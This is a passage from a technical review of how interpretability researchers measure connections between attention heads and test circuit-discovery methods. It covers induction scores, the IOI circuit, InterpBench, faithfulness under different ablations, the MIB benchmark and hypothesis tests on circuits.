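The value is positive when restoring both heads helps more than the sum of the gains from restoring each one separately (synergy), and negative when it helps less (redundancy). The value depends on which other heads are intact, so the same pair can be synergistic in one setting and redundant in another.

Two heads can interact strongly by this measure without being statistically dependent. Heads A and B in the earlier ablation example each lower a name mover's attention to "John" enough to make the other unnecessary. If the loss is one minus the attention to "Mary", restoring either head alone lowers it by 0.86 and restoring both lowers it by 0.88. Their interaction is 0.88 − 0.86 − 0.86 = −0.84, which indicates strong redundancy. But if neither head's signal varies across prompts, their mutual information is zero.

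Aghilar and colleagues applied their method to ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2, few enough to test all 1,024 combinations. They report that the method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs. L9H6 made the prediction worse in its least favourable combination. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that removing this head helped once the other two name movers had been removed.

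Any measure of pairs can miss effects that involve three or more variables. For example, if the target is 1 when an odd number of three independent bits are 1, no two of the bits give any information about it. Some standard interaction scores are then zero for every pair, while others divide the three-way effect among the pairs and give each a value of ¼ or −¼. Zhang and colleagues average pairwise scores, and they acknowledge that their analysis may miss interactions among larger groups of heads.

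## How the metrics are tested

Researchers test the metrics indirectly, in several ways. They cannot compare a metric's results with the right answer because nobody has a complete list of the connections between heads in a model trained on ordinary text.

| Test | What passing it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labelled heads | The metric finds heads that earlier studies linked to a function | The labels may be incomplete, or come from a similar method |
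| Prediction of intervention effects | The metric can stand in for patching, which takes more compute | It shares the limitations of patching |
| Recovery of a known circuit | The metric finds true connections in a model built to contain them | Such models may differ from ordinary ones |
| Comparison with chance | Random heads or circuits would not give the same result | A result can be far from random and still be wrong |
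| Stability across prompts, seeds and models | The result is not peculiar to one experiment | A method can repeat the same error every time |

### Scores for previous-token and induction heads

Many labels come from scores that researchers compute on attention patterns. On a text of $T$ tokens, a head's previous-token score is its average attention to the preceding token:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_{i,\,i-1} .$$

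The prefix-matching score for induction heads uses $n$ random tokens that occur twice in a row. It is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1} .$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, but their chance levels differ. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions has a previous-token score of about 0.042 on a text of 100 tokens, and a prefix-matching score of about 0.014 on two copies of 50 tokens. A head that always attends 49 positions back would get a perfect prefix-matching score on those copies without matching any tokens. Varying the length of the repeated sequence helps distinguish such a head from one that does match tokens.

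HeadVis, a tool that Luger and colleagues built for inspecting heads, computes an induction score on ordinary text. The score is the average attention weight over all pairs of tokens where literal induction would attend from one to the other. It shows whether a head performs induction in practice, but it is harder to interpret. If "the" has occurred ten times and a head divides its attention equally among the ten words that followed, each pair has a weight of only 0.1, even though all of the head's attention goes to induction.

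The score also requires the tokens to match exactly. Luger and colleagues found heads in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that match translations, opposites or sounds instead. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. Its QK matrix matched features for the shared vowel, and its OV matrix copied the line break as in literal induction. A head with a low induction score may therefore still perform a looser kind of induction.

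Scores defined by tokens can also miss the effect of an earlier head. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues traced this to K-composition with an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, so the contrast between Zambia and another country seems to explain the attention only partly.

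### Labels from a single task

Other labels come from the IOI study. Yamagiwa and colleagues used a modified version of them to compare metrics in GPT-2 small, where the Projection Kernel reached an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.395 and the composition score reached 0.265. Before the comparison, they replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which had a higher duplicate-token score in their replication. They also labelled any unlabelled head that ranked in the top ten for its previous-token or induction score. A top-ten rule is somewhat arbitrary, because it would select ten heads even in an untrained model.

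This test ranks pairs of heads but checks only whether the individual heads have a label, so it is less demanding than it looks. A high score between a previous-token head and a name mover would count in a metric's favour, although the IOI study reports no direct connection between them. The test also gives each head only one label, even though Yamagiwa and colleagues found that L10H7, a negative name mover, also has a high induction score.

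Testing on a single task is not enough to determine which general metric is best. The Projection Kernel also did better than the composition score in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, so its advantage is not limited to GPT-2 small, but the labels for those models also came from the IOI task. Yamagiwa and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison on other known circuits, such as those for predicting a later year and completing Python documentation.

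These tests can also be circular. Wang and colleagues found the IOI heads mainly by path patching, so agreement with their labels is not independent evidence for path patching. Weight-based metrics are less affected because the labels come from running the model. But researchers who design a new metric already know the IOI and induction circuits. If they try several formulas and keep the one that recovers these circuits best, the good result partly reflects their choice. Agreement with known circuits can also hide mistakes, as it did in the 2021 composition diagram, where faulty code picked out the induction circuit more clearly than the correct formula did.

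### Models built around a known circuit

Researchers can test a metric on a model they have built themselves, because they already know how its components influence one another. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. For example, one program reverses a sequence, and another calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". According to the paper, compiled models are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features do not overlap, so a metric could do well on them and still fail on a trained model.

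Even a compiled model may not have a single correct circuit. In the model that counts "x" tokens, one edge carries only positional information to an attention head. The edge seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces it with the same information from another input. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that an earlier study tested three discovery methods based on resample ablation against circuits defined by zero ablation, which none of the methods fully recovered. When they instead defined the circuits by resample ablation and adapted the two methods that had scored whole components to score edges, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

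#### Training a model to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted models that contain a known circuit but otherwise resemble ordinary ones. They assign each part of a program to a head or MLP in a new transformer, and then train the transformer on three goals at once:

- It should solve the task without any intervention.
- When the researchers replace the output of a component in the circuit with its output on another input, the answer should change exactly as the program's answer does after the same replacement.
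- When they replace the output of a component outside the circuit, the answer should stay the same.

An earlier training method lacked the last goal, and components outside the intended circuit affected the answer. Of the collection's 86 models, 85 have circuits that come from compiled programs, and one has a simplified IOI circuit.

The weights of these models are distributed much more like those of ordinary models than compiled weights are. Gupta and colleagues also ran a discovery method on all three kinds of model and removed the components it rejected. The accuracies of their models then followed those of ordinary models more closely than the accuracies of compiled models did. But each model is tiny and carries out only one algorithm. In the IOI model, every part of the circuit takes up a whole layer, so it is a poor test of whether a metric can pick out individual heads.

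The circuits also depend on the type of ablation. Mean ablation of components outside the circuit had no effect, but zero ablation did. This is expected because training penalises an outside component only if its output varies between inputs, so the component can still contribute a constant that the model needs.

#### How discovery methods fare

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG and ACDC scored highest. ACDC is an automated procedure that works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and deleting those with little effect. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equally good because the difference between them was not statistically significant. With only 16 models,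 the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until the interventions gave the right answer every time. This resembles the saturation problem, which would explain why averaging gradients between two prompts helped.

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that methods that fail on such simple models will not give faithful results on large ones. This seems too strong. If plain attribution patching failed because of an unusual training procedure, its failure is weak evidence about ordinary models. The same method finds good circuits in several of those models.

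### How the ablation changes a faithfulness score

For an ordinary trained model, researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness instead. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. In this test, the IOI circuit preserved 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference between the two names.

Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit.

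| Change to the experiment | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the correct name first |

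Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges at the specified token positions, which matches the original description of the circuit most closely, gave a median score well over 100%. This means the isolated circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the complete model did.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%, because the second prompt counts as 200%. When the model barely prefers either name, the divisor is close to zero and the percentage can become enormous. This probably explains some of the outliers that Miller and colleagues found, in the tens of thousands of percent, but not the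 wide spread among typical prompts. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit contains everything needed to produce the correct name, including what makes the model produce a name at all. With mean ablation over similar sentences, the circuit doesn't need to contain that part because the averaged activations already supply it. This is a convincing reason not to expect one correct score, but it explains only some of the variation. The number of reference prompts isn't part of the task, so a score that depends on it is imprecise.

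### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

One response to this problem is to make everyone use the same procedure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompts, the altered prompts and the output measure for four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school-level science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers submit a ranking of edges or a set of circuits, which the organisers evaluate on private prompts.

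For a circuit $C$, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model.

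Faithfulness usually depends on how large a circuit may be, so the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. It then calculates two scores from the curve of faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best.

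Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the components that help with the task and matching the model's behavior. The CPR measures success at the first goal, and the CMD measures success at the second. Leaving the negative name movers out of an IOI circuit could raise its faithfulness to 1.5, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

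The table gives the CMD for three combinations of task and model, followed by the area under the ROC curve for a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

| Method of scoring edges | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
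| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average score across both measures. Gradient estimates did better with altered prompts than with average activations, which is unsurprising because the evaluation also uses altered prompts.

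Real patching measures the effects that gradient methods only estimate, yet it found much worse circuits in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they could not run it on enough prompts, and that the effect of removing one edge does not predict the effect of removing many. The second explanation applies to all tests that compare an estimate with real patching. A high correlation shows that the estimate reproduces the effects of single edges, but ranking edges by those effects does not necessarily produce a good circuit.

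On the known circuit, real patching scored 0.28, well below chance. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, about as good as the other methods, so the scores contain information but put the edges in the wrong order. This may be due to how the evaluation handles negative effects, but that is a guess.

Information flow routes are the only method in the table that uses neither interventions nor gradients. The method keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. It usually did better than a random order, but not for IOI in Gemma 2 (0.75 against 0.69) or Llama 3.1 (0.83 against 0.74). The original comparison does not include composition scores, which could not rank all the edges anyway because they do not cover MLPs.

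#### Newer entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

Another team recalculated edge scores on different samples of the training prompts and found that some scores changed sign between samples. The team removed those edges and also changed how it selected the rest. Arad and colleagues describe the results as especially strong, but the gains over EAP-IG were mostly around 0.01, and for multiple choice in Llama 3.1 the CMD was far worse (0.45 against 0.14). The sign changes may be the more useful finding, since a single ranking doesn't show which edges are unstable.

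*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP's relevance rules on Llama 3.1, averaging over three random seeds, and found that they work well for edges between heads and MLPs. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports first place on the official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

Their method learns a score for every edge. At each training step, it picks a random number of edges to keep and partly replaces the others with their values from the altered prompt, replacing the lowest-scoring edges the most. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference in favour of the original answer. Because the number of edges kept varies, the scores give a single ranking that works for circuits of any size.

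Circuits that copied the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. The record CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does. The definitions of the two areas imply that these circuits have a CMD of at least 4.6, whereas a random order of edges has a CMD of about 0.75. The method is therefore extremely good at finding edges that promote the right answer, but this score is not evidence that it reconstructs the model's own computation.

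Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in the CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one size can offset poor values at others. Small circuits also have little effect on the score, because sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the area. A random order scores about 0.25 only because the final circuit is the entire model.

The paper proposes a measure called compactness, which records how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the alternative and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in circuit size. The paper's method also does well on this measure. Compactness cannot exceed 1 and takes account of how small circuits perform, but it still does not penalise a circuit for exaggerating the model's preference.

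### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Benchmark scores rank methods but don't show whether any circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and to four that researchers had found in trained models: induction, IOI, completing a later year, and completing Python documentation.

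| Ideal property | Test | Discovered circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit performs like the model | On random prompts, each does better than the other about equally often | None |
| The circuit contains everything relevant | After its removal, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the original's | Induction |
| The circuit contains nothing superfluous | Removing any of its edges matters more than removing an edge from a random added path | Induction, Python documentation |

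The compiled circuits matched the ideal properties, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The two discovered circuits that passed any test are small and come from toy models. The IOI and year circuits, both from GPT-2 small, passed none of the tests.

A circuit can fail the first test even if it performs almost as well as the model, because the test counts only which of the two does better. For example, a circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail. Passing is weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

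They also compared the circuits with random ones built from random paths between input and output. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though they fall short of the ideal.

Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about 50% of the year circuit's, did not reduce the circuit's faithfulness. Researchers have treated both circuits as the correct answer when testing automated discovery methods, so a method that correctly leaves out a superfluous edge would score lower.

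Measuring the damage from removing a circuit proved unreliable. When Shi and colleagues replaced the activations of the IOI or year circuit with activations from altered prompts, they did more damage than when they replaced all of the model's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing only the circuit may do more damage because it mixes signals from two prompts.

### Test results for each family of metrics

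No family of metrics has passed all the tests, and several have never been tested on a model with a known circuit. In the table, "not faced" means that the studies of these metrics do not report that test.

| Family | Passed | Failed or mixed | Not faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | Finds induction connections in small models | No better than chance on IOI labels for queries and values; changes with preprocessing | Known circuits; interventions on its top-ranked pairs |
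| Projection Kernel | Does better than the composition score on IOI labels in three models | Its ranking is still far from perfect on those labels (0.395 in GPT-2 small, where 1 is perfect) | Known circuits; prediction of intervention effects; labels from other tasks |
| Single directions in the weights | Weight edits confirmed the inhibition directions; directions matched known features in toy models | The piece that scored highest with L9H9 barely mattered for IOI | Unaided search of a whole model |
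| Tracing attention scores on a prompt | Recovers most IOI connections; removing traced signals usually has the expected effect | Also selects many heads outside the known circuit | Known circuits |
| Subcomponent interactions | Ablating q:316 removed attention to recent tokens | New training runs give different subcomponents | Ablation of a single pair in the running model; connections between layers |
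| Ablation and path patching | Circuits found this way are more faithful than random ones | Results change with the replacement; patching edges singly misranked a known circuit | Agreement with labels from an independent method |
| Gradient estimates | Far better than a random order on the benchmark; EAP-IG does well on small known circuits | The plain version fails when gradients are tiny; some edge scores change sign between samples | Known circuits in large models |
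| Statistical dependence | Similar patterns across layers in several models; removing high-scoring heads does more damage than removing random ones | The synergy formula gives high scores to unrelated heads | Known circuits; interventions on pairs; comparison with mismatched recordings |
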